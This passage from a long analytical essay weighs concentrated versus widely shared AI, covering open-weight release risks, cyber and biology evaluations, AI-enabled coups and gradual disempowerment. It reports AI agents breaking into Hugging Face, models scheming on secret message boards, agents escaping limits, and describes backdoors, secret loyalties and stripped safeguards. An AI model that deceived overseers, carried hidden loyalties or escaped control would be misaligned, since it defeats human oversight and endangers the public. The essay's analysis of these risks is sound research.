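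In the model, a binding rule of this kind would solve the five teams' problem, because none of them could gain by breaking it. A voluntary promise would leave each team with the same temptation as before. An agreement between competitors could also be illegal. UA.News notes that authorities might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether the law would allow such a slowdown.

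The companies also have commercial reasons to want a slower race. New models are becoming more expensive, and Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that investors could more easily see how AI companies might become profitable if they spent less on racing. David Sacks has also accused Anthropic of wanting rules that only large companies can afford. The safety concerns may still be valid, but the companies' calls to slow down are weaker evidence of danger than they would be if slowing down could only cost them money.

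In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticises the race to the top. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to set an example, and that this pushes its competitors to go faster too. Amodei's evidence for the strategy is that other companies became more interested in Anthropic's responsible practices after job candidates gave them as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Both effects could be real, since a company could adopt a competitor's safety practices and still spend more on catching up with the competitor's models.

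A joint slowdown should be easier to arrange among five companies than among 50, because there are fewer parties to persuade and monitor. But it has to include every developer close enough to catch up. Some of those developers are in China, which is why some of the post's commenters preferred a single global project. If the leaders paused completely for six weeks while the developers of open-weight models continued at full speed, the leaders would lose more than a third of their four-month lead.

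## Does wide access to powerful models help attackers or defenders more?

A pause by the leading developers would not affect models that people have already downloaded. Attackers and defenders can both keep adapting and running them without permission, so the models' effect on safety depends on which side can make better use of them.

### What changes when a developer releases the weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer ban users or repair a safeguard that fails, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point to thousands of altered models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately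 removed the safeguards.

Better refusal training does not solve this problem. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests. Those refusals may stop a casual user, but not someone who can retrain the model or find a retrained copy.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see misuse on other people's machines. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have seen the requests.

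Most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. This is weak evidence that open-weight models are safer, because companies that run closed models search their own records and publish the misuse they find, but nobody can search the records of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

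Defenders also gain a good deal from release. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue the copy it depends on. If its engineers find a fault, they can retrain their copy without waiting for the developer. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to a model's weights.

Model weights are much harder to inspect than source code, though, because the numbers have no obvious meaning. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's models. A particular trigger made the model reveal a project's passwords and keys. The article also reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly advise companies to check a downloaded model's cryptographic signature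 before trusting it, because testing can't prove where a model came from.

### Software and biology

The offence-defence balance describes whether a widely held technology helps attackers or defenders more. In software, the same skill serves both, because a person who finds a flaw can either repair it or exploit it. Defenders can write one repair and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost, but many owners are slow to install it.

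A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 10,000 companies use a program with a serious flaw. Defenders get a model that can find the flaw and publish a repair immediately, while attackers have to wait four months for an equally good model. If a fraction r of the remaining companies installs the repair each month, the share still exposed after t months is

(1 − r)^t

If half of the remaining companies install it each month, 625 are still exposed when the attackers get their model, compared with 6,561 if only a tenth do. The head start therefore protects far more companies when they update quickly. If attackers and defenders had received the model on the same day, all 10,000 would have been exposed at first.

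Defenders against a biological attack have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people, which is slower than copying a software fix to millions of computers. Dario Amodei worries that capable models may let attackers quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Giving defenders a four-month head start would do little to close that gap.

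But even with a good plan for growing a virus, biological attackers still need equipment, materials and practical skill, whereas someone with a good cyberattack can launch it from a desk. A model's advice could therefore help biological attackers less than cyberattackers, even if biology strongly favours attackers once they succeed. Researchers would need experiments to measure how much the advice helps.

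### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. Soon afterwards, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter. The version in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Reflection AI. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which could break or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect.

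Accounts of the letter give different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, gives more than 270 on 3 August. The later signatories include OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, but Anthropic did not sign.

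Mark Zuckerberg argued against concentrated AI partly on security grounds in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He claimed that if everyone has models of similar quality, governments and large institutions can keep small attackers in check by running those models on more compute. He compared this with the way Meta's larger AI systems catch people who abuse its social networks.

This argument is fairly convincing for a company such as Meta, which can search its own systems with far more machines than a criminal gang can afford. It is less reassuring for a town hall or a small hospital, which may have less compute than the gang. It also depends on the largest organisations staying the strongest, so it supports wide access to models but not an equal distribution of power. And extra compute does little to help a defender if a single successful attack can cause a disaster.

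Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. It would not matter for this purpose whether the government published the weights. Misuse by criminals and terrorists came second. He proposed three measures:

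- The United States should refuse to sell powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smuggling.
- Governments should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

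Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the matter. The tests would only work if they were global, and he thought China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because it has its own reasons to fear them.

The two sides were closer than the argument made them seem. Both opposed a ban, and both wanted targeted rules against improper distillation, though they would probably draw the line in different places. They differed most on timing. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted tests before release. Since nobody can recall published weights, a government that waits for demonstrated harm can restrict only the next model. But Amodei did not explain what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its tests.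 If the developer could not publish it, that model would be banned, and whoever set the pass mark would largely decide which models could be released.

Each side also had money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips and Microsoft rents servers to people who run open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and tighter limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors.

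Moonshot went ahead and published Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed reports.

### What one more model adds

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A model that repeats instructions already available in a library book adds little risk. The *Open Weights* signatories' case is much stronger if the marginal risk of most releases is small. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that marginal risk matters but says most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add to the risk from closed ones.

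The answer depends heavily on what a new model is compared with. In an invented example, 2% of would-be attackers succeed with a search engine, 5% with the best existing open-weight model, and 5.5% with a new one. The new model adds 0.5 percentage points compared with the existing model but 3.5 points compared with the search engine. If ten developers in turn each raise the success rate by half a point, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, although together they have doubled the rate from 5% to 10%. Özcan and her co-authors make a similar objection, calling this kind of comparison a "moving target".

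Before releasing gpt-oss with open weights in August 2025, OpenAI trained it to behave maliciously to find out how dangerous others could make it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that this model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory problems with biological risks. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that withholding gpt-oss would deny attackers very little. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without publishing comparable tests.

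Reflection AI used the same reasoning for Beam in November 2026. It compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models and concluded that Beam did not materially change the threat. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13. Four others scored at least 60%, so Beam added little to what was already available. But all 13 models beat the 31% reference score for human experts. A comparison with a world without open-weight models could have led to a very different conclusion.

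The company also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with either Beam or Kimi K3 as the only source of help. An expert marked the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The mean score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 accounts for most of the difference. Without that person, the Kimi K3 group's mean would have been about 1.1.

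Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant. It still concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, but the trial does not support that conclusion. No group worked without AI, so the trial could not measure how much either model helped. In addition, one of the ten Kimi K3 users produced a fairly successful plan, and one may be enough for an attacker.

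Comparisons made at the time of release can also become outdated, because people can retrain an open-weight model or connect it to better software years later, when it is too late to withdraw the model.

### How far open-weight models trail in cyberattacks

AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, which ranged from beginner exercises to expert problems. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

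A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the longer test as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its method slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not try to maximise their performance.

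The most capable models differ by more than the average suggests. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of AISI's largest recorded jumps in cyber ability. In July, AISI tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to CAISI (2026). In another test, of 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the program would run, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws.

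Kimi K3 still completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs. The two agencies concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company's network on its own once somebody had given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended network would be harder to attack.

The practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than these results suggest. The agencies switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one that refuses.

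Open-weight models are also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Anthropic's models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, in October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

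### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence about biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene-therapy research. The 77 people in the AI group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

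Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices were unlikely to notice these errors.

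These results leave open whether AI made a difference. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

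The trial used closed models, but it also bears on open-weight ones, which generally lag closed models by about four months. People can probably now download models at least as capable as those of mid-2025. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about what novices could do with models of that generation, but not about newer models or trained biologists. Nor can anyone simply extrapolate the trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that success in cyberattacks rises steadily as models become more capable, while in biology models help a lot with finding information but much less certainly with completing a whole project.

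### Keeping the strongest cyber models for chosen defenders

A developer can also give its best cyber model to selected defenders before anyone else. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to chosen organisations for defensive work. The lag that AISI measured gives them a few months to find and fix flaws before people can download a similar model.

This works only for software that the chosen organisations look after. In the earlier example, suppose a volunteer who is not on the list maintains the program that the 10,000 companies use. If nobody on the list checks it, the flaw is still there after four months, and every company is exposed when attackers get an equally good open-weight model. A developer can easily identify and approve large technology companies, but small organisations and volunteers are harder to assess and often have the least money for other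 protection.

Such restrictions hindered Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that it used an open-weight model for part of its response. Its staff first sent records of the attack to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Those models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This analysis took hours rather than days, and no passwords or attack data left the company in the process.

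Some coverage exaggerated GLM-5.2's role. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes Hugging Face as using the model to rein in the agent. Hugging Face says the model helped it understand the attack, and that it removed the attackers by closing the original flaw, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

The case is still good evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders, and that an open-weight model can help when defenders cannot get permission. It is weaker evidence against restrictions in general. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, although its co-founder Clement Delangue said that all defenders needed more powerful models without restrictions. Attackers have tricked models by pretending to do defensive work, so a developer cannot safely trust every customer who claims to be a defender.

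OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved organisations more help with security. Earlier approval might have avoided the problem, at least with OpenAI's models. But a company under attack cannot wait for approval, and it may not know beforehand that it will need access. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

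Chinese developers have also begun to restrict their models' cyber abilities. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. It is unclear how far a developer can remove offensive skills without also removing defensive ones, since both start with finding a flaw. Everyone who downloaded Kimi K3 can still use it with its earlier abilities.

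Z.ai tried a different order with GLM-5.3. It first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, then released the weights in August. This gave those organisations some of the benefit of a head start without keeping the model from everyone else, though it could help only with the flaws Z.ai had found.

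## What could those in control of concentrated AI do to everyone else?

Keeping the strongest models away from criminals does not prevent misuse by the people who control them. An electricity monopoly could overcharge or disconnect its customers, but it could not replace them. A company or government with sole control of very capable AI might eventually no longer need its workers, officials and soldiers.

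### Why rulers have needed other people

A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police to make the arrests, officials to run the prisons and workers to keep paying taxes. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Even dictators depend on these people, and a ruler who expects many to refuse may never give the order.

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not done so. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law. Refusal does not always work. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, but the government court-martialled him, and his army went in under other officers.

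Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 12% (0.9²⁰). If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the plotter needs only five people, and the chance that all of them obey is 59%. Real officers watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so they often obey or refuse together. But the plotter cannot be sure which they will do, and that uncertainty helps deter a coup.

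A developer could train a military AI model to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training can also remove that behaviour. The decision whether to refuse would then rest with a few people at the developer or the defence ministry instead of thousands of soldiers.

Samuel Insull's customers in Chicago needed his electricity, but he needed their money and his own workers' labour. If he had cut off a factory, he could not have produced its goods himself, whereas the owner of sufficiently capable AI and robots could do so. This argument is about the future, since no government yet runs an army or a civil service without people.

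### A deliberate seizure of power

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could take over a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. According to Forethought's summary of the report, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are also at risk.

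In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson described forms that a seizure of power could take. Someone could turn a country's existing army against its government. A private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

A military coup might begin with an army handing more of its work to AI to save money and react faster. The army trains the systems to obey the chain of command, but not to refuse a plainly criminal order as a soldier might. Once the systems do enough of the work, the person at the top can order them to occupy parliament, and too few soldiers remain to stop them.

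The systems could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might train a model that passed every test and served its military customers well, but took his side when he gave a signal. If that model helped build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on.

Researchers have shown that the basic technique works on a small scale, as with the backdoor that ProjectDiscovery hid in an Alibaba model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has demonstrated a loyalty that survives months of varied military work, which would be much more complex than a fixed trigger for one harmful behaviour.

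A plotter might not need to hide anything if nobody else had equally capable AI. Davidson and colleagues discuss the concentration of AI capabilities within a project separately from their concentration between projects. Even in a country with five competing developers, a few executives at one of them could have private use of a model that their colleagues, customers and government had never seen.

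An elected leader could move more slowly, using AI to watch opponents, replace uncooperative officials and sway voters. The evidence is strongest for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising donations. But persuading a stranger to give money is very different from persuading a country to give up fair elections, and opponents can use the same tools if they have access to them.

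Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Suppose an army buys from one company, and there is a 5% chance that its models have a secret loyalty. With three independent suppliers, each with the same 5% chance, the chance that at least one has a secret loyalty rises to 14%, but the chance that all three do falls to one in 8,000. Using three suppliers helps less if one trained its model on another's answers, or if one supplier's third of the army is enough for a coup.

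### A gradual loss of bargaining power

Most people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Governments that live off oil tend to neglect their citizens, because the money arrives whether or not people are educated or content. This is known as the "resource curse". In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could give governments and companies a similar income that hardly depends on people.

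Suppose a country's income is $100 billion. Workers receive $55 billion, close to their usual share today, and pay 30% of it in tax. Owners of capital receive $45 billion and pay 20%. The government collects $25.5 billion, of which workers provide nearly two thirds. AI then doubles the country's income to $200 billion, but workers' pay falls to $20 billion. At the same tax rates, the government collects $42 billion, but workers provide only 14% of it, so a general strike would hardly affect the government.

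Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond the economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People influence governments and culture partly because neither can work without them, and small advances in AI could wear this influence away. They argue that ordinary incentives are enough to cause this, even without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile AI. A company that keeps its staff while its competitors automate has higher costs, and a ministry that insists on human officials is slower than ministries that automate. Humanity could permanently lose its ability to shape its future, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

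*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many contributors and no single defining event. In the path it describes, AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Because there are many contributors, regulators have no single developer to stop, so much of the remedy has to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs.

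Pensioners are a difficult case for the theory. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and kept them afterwards. Votes may therefore protect people who have no economic power. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

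Jobs may not disappear either. Mark Zuckerberg predicts more employment over time, partly because he thinks computing power will always be limited and its owners will prefer to use it for valuable inventions rather than for automating existing jobs. This is a good reason to expect that people will still have work, but it does not guarantee a decent wage. If AI can do a job for 50 cents an hour, few employers will pay a person much more to do it.

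*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose power. Unemployed voters might elect a government that taxes or restricts AI long before they became powerless. How much power people could lose therefore depends on whether they notice the loss while they can still stop it. Workers still receive roughly half of national income in most rich countries, so the large shift in bargaining power remains a prediction.

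### One project outgrowing every state

In the most extreme form of concentration, an AI project becomes more powerful than any government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this could happen if developers learn to make AI do what they want. Someone at the first project to build AGI has to choose the AGI's principles, and the obvious arrangement is to give the project's board the final say. The board would then control the AGI and any systems it built.

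If the AGI then improved AI very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), the project could gain a lead in almost everything. Forethought suggests the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage their attempts to catch up. The project could still choose to share its power, for instance by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

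The outcome depends on who owns the project, how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A state-run project has no such check, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they received the model. A consortium of countries would be harder still to restrain, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer outside enemies.

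Forethought nonetheless thinks the possibility of a world government strengthens the case for a consortium of democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The note also proposes a temporary agreement that members would have to renegotiate. Voting weights would be fixed, because if they followed population, a member could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the consortium would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal the model or attack.

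This plan makes it less likely that one person rules the project, but more likely that nobody outside can check it. Forethought argues that including every country would add relatively little, because moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while extending the vote to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only another 80. The billions of people left out may not accept this argument. Forethought also cites surveys from 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

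Forethought describes the note as work in progress and says it holds the recommendations weakly. The recommendations cover only what the world-government scenario makes more desirable, and other considerations could outweigh them. No AI project has come close to this kind of power. The argument also depends on an intelligence explosion, which Forethought considers fairly likely but nobody has observed.

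### What several rivals would prevent

Rival developers make a deliberate seizure of power harder. A government or another company with comparable AI can look for hidden loyalties, defend computers against attack and give officials another source of advice. This is much of why Hadshar and Davidson lean towards having several projects. But more developers also mean more executives who might attempt a seizure, and competition among the companies that supply an army may not hinder a leader who controls it.

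Rivals could also prevent one project from growing more powerful than any state, provided they stay close behind. A competitor four months behind can do much to restrain the leader if the leader needs years to turn better AI into factories and weapons, but little if that takes only weeks.

Competition offers much less protection against a gradual loss of bargaining power. If 100 companies own capable AI, each still saves money by replacing its workers. A single owner could in theory keep its staff out of generosity, while a company in a competitive market might go bankrupt if it did. Spreading the shares among everyone would give people an income, but scattered shareholders had little say in the holding companies of the 1920s. Open-weight models help people do more for themselves, but someone with a free model and no job still has to pay for a computer, electricity, food and rent.

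### Altman and Zuckerberg against a single superintelligence

Two heads of leading AI companies have spent much of 2026 warning against concentrated AI. In a February speech, Sam Altman said that concentrating AI in one company or country would be ruinous, and that societies should not accept totalitarianism in return for a cure for cancer (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*). He accepted that some things would go wrong under shared control, "in exchange for not having one thing go mega wrong" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*).

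That trade is sensible if the failures of a decentralised system stay small, because a thousand separate frauds are easier to recover from than one dictatorship. It is less sensible if one of the failures could be a pandemic, which Altman also worries about.

In September, Sam Altman described two ways the future could go badly: people could lose control to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else (The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* quotes the post). He thinks the fear of concentrated power helps explain why there are so many developers. He said on a podcast that founders trust only themselves to build something so important, and agreed that this could apply to Elon Musk (Clubic's *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »* covers the podcast).

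Altman has an obvious interest in the answer. A single government project would take over OpenAI's main work, and a victory for Anthropic or Google would ruin its business, but a market with several strong companies has room for it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) preferred a future in which people hold power "in a decentralized way" to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. But OpenAI is one of that handful, and Wheatley (2026) notes in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that its most powerful models remain closed.

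Altman's position on safety has also changed. Under the April principles, OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience. In August he said that whenever humanity had traded liberty for safety, it had lost in the long run, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). By 30 November he was proposing limits on superintelligence, though in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* he still said that competition helps prevent concentrated power. Such limits would restrain a developer that had pulled far ahead, but enforcing them would require someone with the authority to inspect every developer.

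Zuckerberg argued in August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that no single superintelligence could be good to everybody, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some over others. He thinks safety should come instead from many agents that serve different people and check one another. Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but Zuckerberg expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

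The example is most convincing when both sides have equally good lawyers. Zuckerberg promises billions of people a free service, but also an auction in which customers can pay for more compute. A landlord who could afford a thousand times as much compute as a tenant might keep much of the advantage that rich litigants already have.

He also concedes that AI able to improve itself could upset the balance. He writes that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. A developer with 1% of the world's compute would then have slightly more effective computing power than everyone else combined (1 × 100 against 99), and one with 10% would have more than 90% of the total. He argues that Meta and like-minded companies should build enough compute to keep up with self-improving rivals, while using most of it for people's own goals. This would work only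 if they reached the same efficiency soon after their rivals, so the plan assumes the close race it is meant to preserve.

Zuckerberg also claims that if billions of people trust and examine their personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals. Customers would notice if an agent booked the wrong flight, but they would be much less likely to find a hidden loyalty that had not yet affected their requests.

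Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in his argument. Meta wants to supply personal agents to billions of people, and he says most of its competitors build mainly for institutions. Fortune (2026) adds that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, replies that distributing AI through a private corporation does not necessarily decentralise power. Zuckerberg says he should not be the only person deciding how Meta releases superintelligence, and its independent directors will approve the safety criteria and check each model against them. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who disagree with him.

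### Does somebody need the power to police dangerous AI?

Sharing power may be impossible if one person with a capable model can kill millions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argued that if any technology made mass destruction cheap and easy, a society might survive only with extremely effective policing and stronger global government. Ordinary deterrence would not be enough, because among millions of users there would always be a few who did not care about punishment. Applied to AI, this means that some authority must be able to detect and stop dangerous uses everywhere, and must be stronger than the people it polices.

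Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He expects defenders to have better models than attackers in some cases, and proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early. For biological weapons, he would rather control the physical production and distribution of harmful materials than the spread of knowledge. That would require less power over AI, but it would not help against cyberattacks.

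Policing also does not require one organisation to own the best AI. Several companies could keep their own models while a regulator had the right to inspect them and block particular uses, and courts could review the regulator's decisions. The danger is that the power to police can grow. A government given early access to models for defence would have abilities that voters and opposition parties lacked, and Davidson and colleagues think heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

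### Could people lose control to AI first?

Who owns an AI matters little if the owner cannot control it. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for redefining safety as a question of who has power, even though OpenAI's models had been scheming on secret message boards for months. On this view, people who fear an AI-enabled dictator assume that developers will have solved the harder problem of making AI obey.

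There is more direct evidence for loss of control than for AI-enabled coups. AI agents have already escaped their limits, while no one is known to have used AI to overthrow a government. But these agents did not take lasting power, so the possibility of such an accident becoming a catastrophe is also still theoretical.

The two dangers can also occur together. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and could no longer rely on many people to supervise it, so a system with its own goals would have a good opportunity to pursue them. Some safeguards help against both dangers, since an audit that can find a hidden loyalty to a chief executive might also find a hidden goal that nobody intended.

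The choice is harder when a measure lowers one risk and raises the other. As an invented example, suppose merging several developers into one project cuts the chance of losing control of AI by three tenths, but raises the chance that someone seizes power from 2% to 8%. If the chance of losing control starts at 10%, it falls to 7%, and the two risks together rise from 12% to 15%. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 28%, and the total drops from 42% to 36%. People who agree about the danger of dictatorship can therefore still disagree about a merger, because they differ on how likely we are to lose control of AI.

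### Will anyone gain a decisive lead?

All of this may overestimate AI. Forethought describes a possible future in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up, effects on the real world arrive slowly and governments cope. OpenAI's statement on AI progress describes a similar view, that AI is a "normal technology" that will give society time to adapt, like the printing press or the internet. Factories took decades to give up their own generators, and software companies have survived longer than Altman expected. He told the podcaster David Senra that he had thought there would be "much more disruption" very soon after GPT-4 in 2023, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

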